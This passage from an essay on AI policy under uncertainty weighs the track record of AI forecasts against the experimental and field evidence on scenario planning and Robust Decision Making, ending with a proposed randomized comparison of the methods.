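A policy that copes with many futures usually does worse than the best policy for the future that actually arrives. Whether robustness is worth that loss depends on how often forecasts are wrong. The fictional scores used earlier for waiting, licensing and standby give a rough idea. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out fast and dangerous or manageable, and a forecaster picks the right one with probability r. A minister who follows the forecast licenses if it is "dangerous" and waits if it is "manageable". This scores 76.25 on average when the forecast is right and 30 when it is wrong, so the expected score is

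76.25r + 30(1 − r).

A minister who always chooses standby scores 62.5 on average. Following the forecast is better only if the forecaster is right more than about 70 per cent of the time.

### How wrong AI forecasts have been

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the AI 2027 scenario's quantitative measures in its first year was roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, developments that the scenario places two years after its publication would take about three years. But the grading mainly covers the early part of the scenario, before AI starts to speed up AI research, so the rate could change.

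Eli Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's timeline was similar to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The slower pace was therefore a miss for that forecast, not just the result of choosing a deliberately fast story.

The AI Futures Project graded its own work, but some measures were hard to grade, such as uplift, or how much AI speeds up the people who use it. The group told a reader that its uplift estimate for early 2025 had been too high because METR hadn't yet published a study in which AI slowed programmers down. The reader had pointed out that reported speedups for Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, ranged from 30 to 700 per cent. Forecasters who can't agree on how useful AI is today will struggle to predict how much it will speed up research next year. Revenue is easier to measure. One of the scenario's authors noted in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that AI companies'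 revenue was higher than predicted and that the gap was growing.

Other people also expected too much AI progress in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded public predictions, includes Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year, graded mostly false, and another forecaster's offer to bet up to 100,000 that a particular company would have AGI by the end of the year, graded false. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters as a group also overestimated progress, though its author didn't think they should change their views much as a result.

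Other forecasts have underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert, who gave 2050 for AGI, is substantially underestimating progress. Todd's review found that most forecasters had expected too little over the previous 18 months. These findings are compatible with the Epoch AI result because they cover partly different periods, forecasters and measures. A government that adjusted its forecasts to offset the previous year's error could easily make them worse.

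The overshoot in 2025 is also only weak evidence against short timelines. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. But someone can expect rapid progress on tests and still think AGI is far off because they doubt the tests measure what matters. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize.

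### Short trends and distant dates

Forecasts based on trends can be useful over short periods even when the measured trend is wrong. The table shows the error for a planner who assumed that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months when it actually doubles every four.

| Time ahead | Growth the planner expected | Actual growth | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.6-fold |
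| 1 year | 3.3-fold | 8-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 2 years | 11-fold | 64-fold | 6-fold |
| 3 years | 35-fold | 512-fold | 14-fold |

A planner choosing tests for the next six months would have made them somewhat too easy, and one designing a three-year programme would have prepared for much weaker systems than the ones that arrived. Planners could limit the damage by measuring the trend again every few months as new models provide results. Sarma and colleagues also cite scaling laws as a useful signal, since these describe how model performance has improved fairly regularly as developers used more computing power and data.

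Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have no comparable record. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field lacks forecasts with known outcomes, which it would need to check how reliable its methods are. In the surveys of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart. The median for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116, so at least one of those two dates will be wrong by 24 years or more. Rewording a question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

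Estimates on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, have fallen from about 50 years to about five. Sarma and colleagues think the general direction is informative, because estimates from surveys, forecasting sites and models based on computing power have all moved earlier. But forecasters read the same news and each other's work, so they could all have overreacted to the same few years of progress.

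A single outcome also couldn't show whose forecast was right. In late 2024 or earlier, one forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 2025. No model did, but four in ten forecasts made at that level of confidence should fail. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives the usual remedy of collecting many such judgments. Generals who give their battles a 70 per cent chance of success, for instance, should win about 70 per cent of them. He adds that this is difficult in national security, where important events are rare, officials seldom state probabilities and the most important judgments are often classified. The arrival of AGI is even rarer because it can happen only once.

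So nobody knows whether AGI forecasters meet the 70 per cent threshold in the example. This uncertainty is a reason to consider methods that rely less on the dates they predict, but it doesn't show that those methods work.

### Do scenarios make people less sure of themselves?

Scenario planners have used their methods for decades with little testing. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) cites a count of 23 ways to create scenarios, few of which have been tested for effectiveness.

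Much of the early research asked whether scenarios reduce overconfidence. Schoemaker reported two experiments on this question in a 1993 article. MBA students estimated figures such as a company's future profit margin and gave a range that they were 90 per cent sure contained the answer. After working through scenarios, they gave wider ranges. He suggested that one bias was counteracting another. The conjunction fallacy may make an extreme but vivid future seem likely enough that people widen a range that overconfidence had made too narrow.

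Schoemaker had no control group, so his students might have widened their ranges just because they had spent longer thinking. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), who did have a control group, asked psychology undergraduates to forecast things like Chicago's murder rate and the world's population over five decades. Those who read one or more scenarios became more confident than those who read none. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) suggest in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* that the opposite results could also reflect how well the students knew the subject, since Schoemaker's MBA students had chosen issues familiar to them.

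Derbyshire and colleagues later failed to reproduce Schoemaker's findings in a similar experiment, and took this as evidence against his explanation. Schoemaker objected that his 1993 experiments hadn't directly tested that explanation and that later researchers had used different procedures. Derbyshire and colleagues accepted both points but replied that his original article should have described the procedures in more detail. They also stressed that no single experiment could settle the question. For now, a government shouldn't count on a scenario exercise to make its officials more cautious.

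In his long study of expert forecasts, Philip Tetlock found that scenario exercises led experts to inflate the probabilities of the outcomes they had imagined. This can happen when people break one possibility into several vivid paths and judge each separately. For example, officials might assign a 40 per cent chance to each of three ways of first losing control of AI: an accident, theft or a system's own plan. Only one can come first, so the probabilities cannot total 120 per cent. A facilitator can catch this mistake by making the probabilities add up, but only if the exercise includes them.

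Scenarios may help more with framing bias, in which people's choices change depending on how the same facts are described. For example, a licence that stops 90 per cent of dangerous models sounds better than one that lets 10 per cent through. In a 2013 study of students, Meissner and Wulf found that using scenarios reduced framing bias. The students also rated their own decisions more highly. The drop in bias is useful evidence, but the ratings are much weaker evidence because people can be pleased with a bad decision.

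### Asking for surprises

Scenario teams usually ask for "plausible" futures, hoping that people will think more widely than if asked for "probable" ones. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested this with 264 graduates recruited online. Participants saw diagrams of what drives British house prices and English deaths from COVID-19, with the figures for August 2021. The researchers then asked them for high and low values for a later date, randomly assigning each person to give "probable", "plausible" or "surprising" values.

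| Word in the question | Average gap between high and low house price | Average gap between high and low monthly deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | About £76,000 | About 5,100 |
| Plausible | About £91,000 | About 7,400 |
| Surprising | About £193,000 | About 25,000 |

"Plausible" widened the range slightly for house prices and had no clear effect for deaths. "Surprising" had a much larger effect on both. The average for deaths under "surprising" is unreliable, though, because the answers varied so much that a few enormous guesses probably raised it. More complicated diagrams didn't produce wider ranges.

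Random assignment makes this good evidence that the word affects the ranges people give. It doesn't show that wider ranges lead to better plans, and the participants worked alone on subjects in which they weren't experts. An AI scenario team could still try the change with little effort. When asking how fast AI could "plausibly" progress by 2030, it could also ask for a surprising answer and compare the two.

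### What happened when freight planners used scenarios

Phadnis and colleagues studied people more like those who would plan for AI. They ran one-day workshops at a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal agency in the United States. Executives, officials and other specialists assessed investments such as roads, railways and ports over a 30-year horizon, knowing that the agencies would consider their advice.

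At the first two workshops, each specialist judged the investments before seeing any scenarios. The researchers then assigned everyone to one of three or four scenarios. Each group discussed its scenario and used poker chips to vote for the investments that would be most useful in it and to veto the most wasteful. After lunch, the groups compared results. The specialists answered the original questions again after the morning session and at the end of the day.

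The specialists changed many of their judgments, but their overall confidence stayed about the same. At the port, they changed almost 70 per cent of their judgments by the end of the day, while their average confidence went from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent. Changes after the morning session tended to fit the scenario. When specialists changed their judgment of an investment their group considered useful, 63 per cent became more favourable, compared with 47 per cent of all changed judgments. When their group considered the investment wasteful, 69 per cent became less favourable, compared with 53 per cent of all changed judgments.

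These figures may exaggerate the scenario's influence, because the people whose judgments the researchers were tracking also voted, in their groups, on what counted as useful. But the figures fit the earlier warnings about anchoring. If a department gave its staff only AI 2027 to read, they would probably start to favour whatever helps in that scenario. Giving them the OECD's plateau scenario instead could push them the other way.

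People who began with the highest confidence changed only about 36 per cent of their judgments. In the first workshop, everyone else changed about 70 per cent. Part of this gap comes from how change was measured, since someone who is already certain can't become more certain. Still, a minister who is sure that AI is hype, or that it will arrive in 2027, may be among the people a scenario exercise affects least.

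The third workshop measured preference for flexibility by having the federal agency's 27 specialists choose how to invest in 13 types of infrastructure, with options ranging from specific projects to a general fund. The share of choices for the least flexible option fell from 65 to 50 per cent after the exercise, while the share for the two most flexible rose from 20 to 34 per cent.

This is the most encouraging result for scenario planning, because its supporters often want flexibility. But none of the workshops had a control group, since the agencies wanted everyone's advice, and a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. The questionnaire also told people how flexible each option was, which could have steered them toward the answer the organisers hoped for. The 351 pairs of answers came from only 27 people, so they are weaker evidence than 351 independent pairs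 would be. No one checked later whether the flexible investments worked out better.

### Scenarios against forecasts

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) reports the closest test of the two orders of work. Participants had to recommend a way to manage a fishery with several goals and a lot of uncertainty. They all used software that encouraged them to explore many options, but some had a version built around forecasts and others a version built around scenarios. According to an earlier Columbia University description of the project, also titled *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, the forecasts would be best-estimate probabilities.

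The two groups explored the options in much the same way but chose differently. People with scenarios were significantly more likely to choose strategies that did well across the full range of uncertainties, largely because they paid more attention to the worst futures. This supports the claim that how analysts present uncertainty can affect people's choices, even when people look at similar options.

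Whether the choice was better depends on the probabilities. Suppose one fishing limit produces a catch of 50 in each of ten futures, while another produces 70 in nine of them and nothing in the tenth. The first is more robust, but if all ten futures are equally likely, the second averages 63, which is 13 more. Choosing the first to avoid the worst case might be sensible if catching nothing would ruin the town, but not if the town could easily buy fish elsewhere. The project originally planned to measure how often people found the successful adaptive strategy, or made the "right" decision. An experiment that treats robust choices as right can show that scenarios lead people to make those choices, but it can't show that people should make them.

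Lempert also helped develop RDM, so a replication by researchers with no stake in the method would be valuable. A fishery is a much easier problem than AI, because the researchers had a model of it and could work out which strategies were robust.

Scenarios can also make decisions worse. In an experiment on product demand, participants saw past sales, forecast future sales and decided how much to produce. Those who also received a best-case and a worst-case scenario made less accurate forecasts, and their production decisions were further from the optimum. They seemed to focus on the scenario that matched the latest sales figure and discount the other. An AI minister could similarly believe the fast scenario after an impressive model release and the slow one after a disappointing release. This experiment is unusual in having a correct answer to compare with people's decisions, but forecasting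 works best on problems like this one, where next month's sales can be predicted from a record of past sales.

Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, tested the boxes that scenario discovery produces, using behavioural experiments and structured interviews with decision-makers. These methods can show whether officials understand a description such as "capabilities double in under five months" and find it useful, but not whether the resulting policy prevents harm.

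### Evidence from real organisations

Results from real organisations would be more persuasive, but they are harder to interpret. In 2001 Phelps and colleagues found that companies using scenario planning had faster growth and higher profits. Phadnis and colleagues object that success could lead to scenario planning instead, because successful companies may be more likely to have the money and time for it. Results from governments are also hard to interpret. For example, a comparison of Singapore with another country couldn't separate the effect of Singapore's scenarios from that of its long-lasting government.

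Supporters more often tell success stories. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes how a credit union survived the collapse of its only corporate sponsor, the energy company Enron, in 2001. Its managers had considered scenarios in which they couldn't depend on Enron for growth, and had reduced their reliance on it. The scenarios plausibly helped. But a credit union that paid to reduce its reliance on a sponsor that then prospered would be unlikely to be written about, so such stories can't show how often scenario planning is worth the effort. Shell's preparation for the 1973 oil crisis has the same weakness as evidence.

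Unlike many methods, RDM has changed real plans, including those for the Colorado River. However, researchers can't test whether it improved results there, because there is no identical river whose planners used an ordinary forecast. The low reservoirs of 2025 don't show that RDM failed, since the 2012 study had identified such dry conditions as a risk. No published evaluation appears to have measured whether agencies that use RDM get better results than similar agencies that don't.

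The evidence on AI exercises is thinner. Girven describes RAND's 52 crisis simulations as a growing body of evidence about how people reason when technology moves faster than they can understand it. Records of what players discuss, decide and hesitate over can show which questions confuse them and what information they ask for. To find out whether players handle a crisis better afterwards, RAND would need to compare them with similar people who hadn't taken part.

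### The comparison nobody has made

No published study appears to compare scenario planning with RDM on AI policy or a similar problem. Gong and colleagues compared scenarios with forecasts, and the other experiments mostly compared people before and after they used scenarios. Ministers choosing between written scenarios and a large RDM modelling project therefore have to rely on reasoning about how each method works.

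Researchers could run a fairer test by randomly giving teams of officials a probability forecast, four written scenarios or an RDM analysis, then asking every team to choose between waiting, licensing and standby for a fictional country. The teams would play out their choices in futures written by people who hadn't seen any of those materials, including some futures that none of the materials covered. Judges who didn't know which method a team had used could score the results.

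Such a test would need about 170 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a large improvement, such as a rise in the share of good decisions from 50 to 65 per cent. RAND has run 52 simulations, and a test with that many teams, split into two groups of 26, would have only about a one in five chance. Researchers could use fewer teams by giving each one several decisions, though a team's decisions would tend to resemble one another. The test would also depend on its designers' assumptions about how AI developers behave, and the method that worked better in their fictional country might not do so in a real one.
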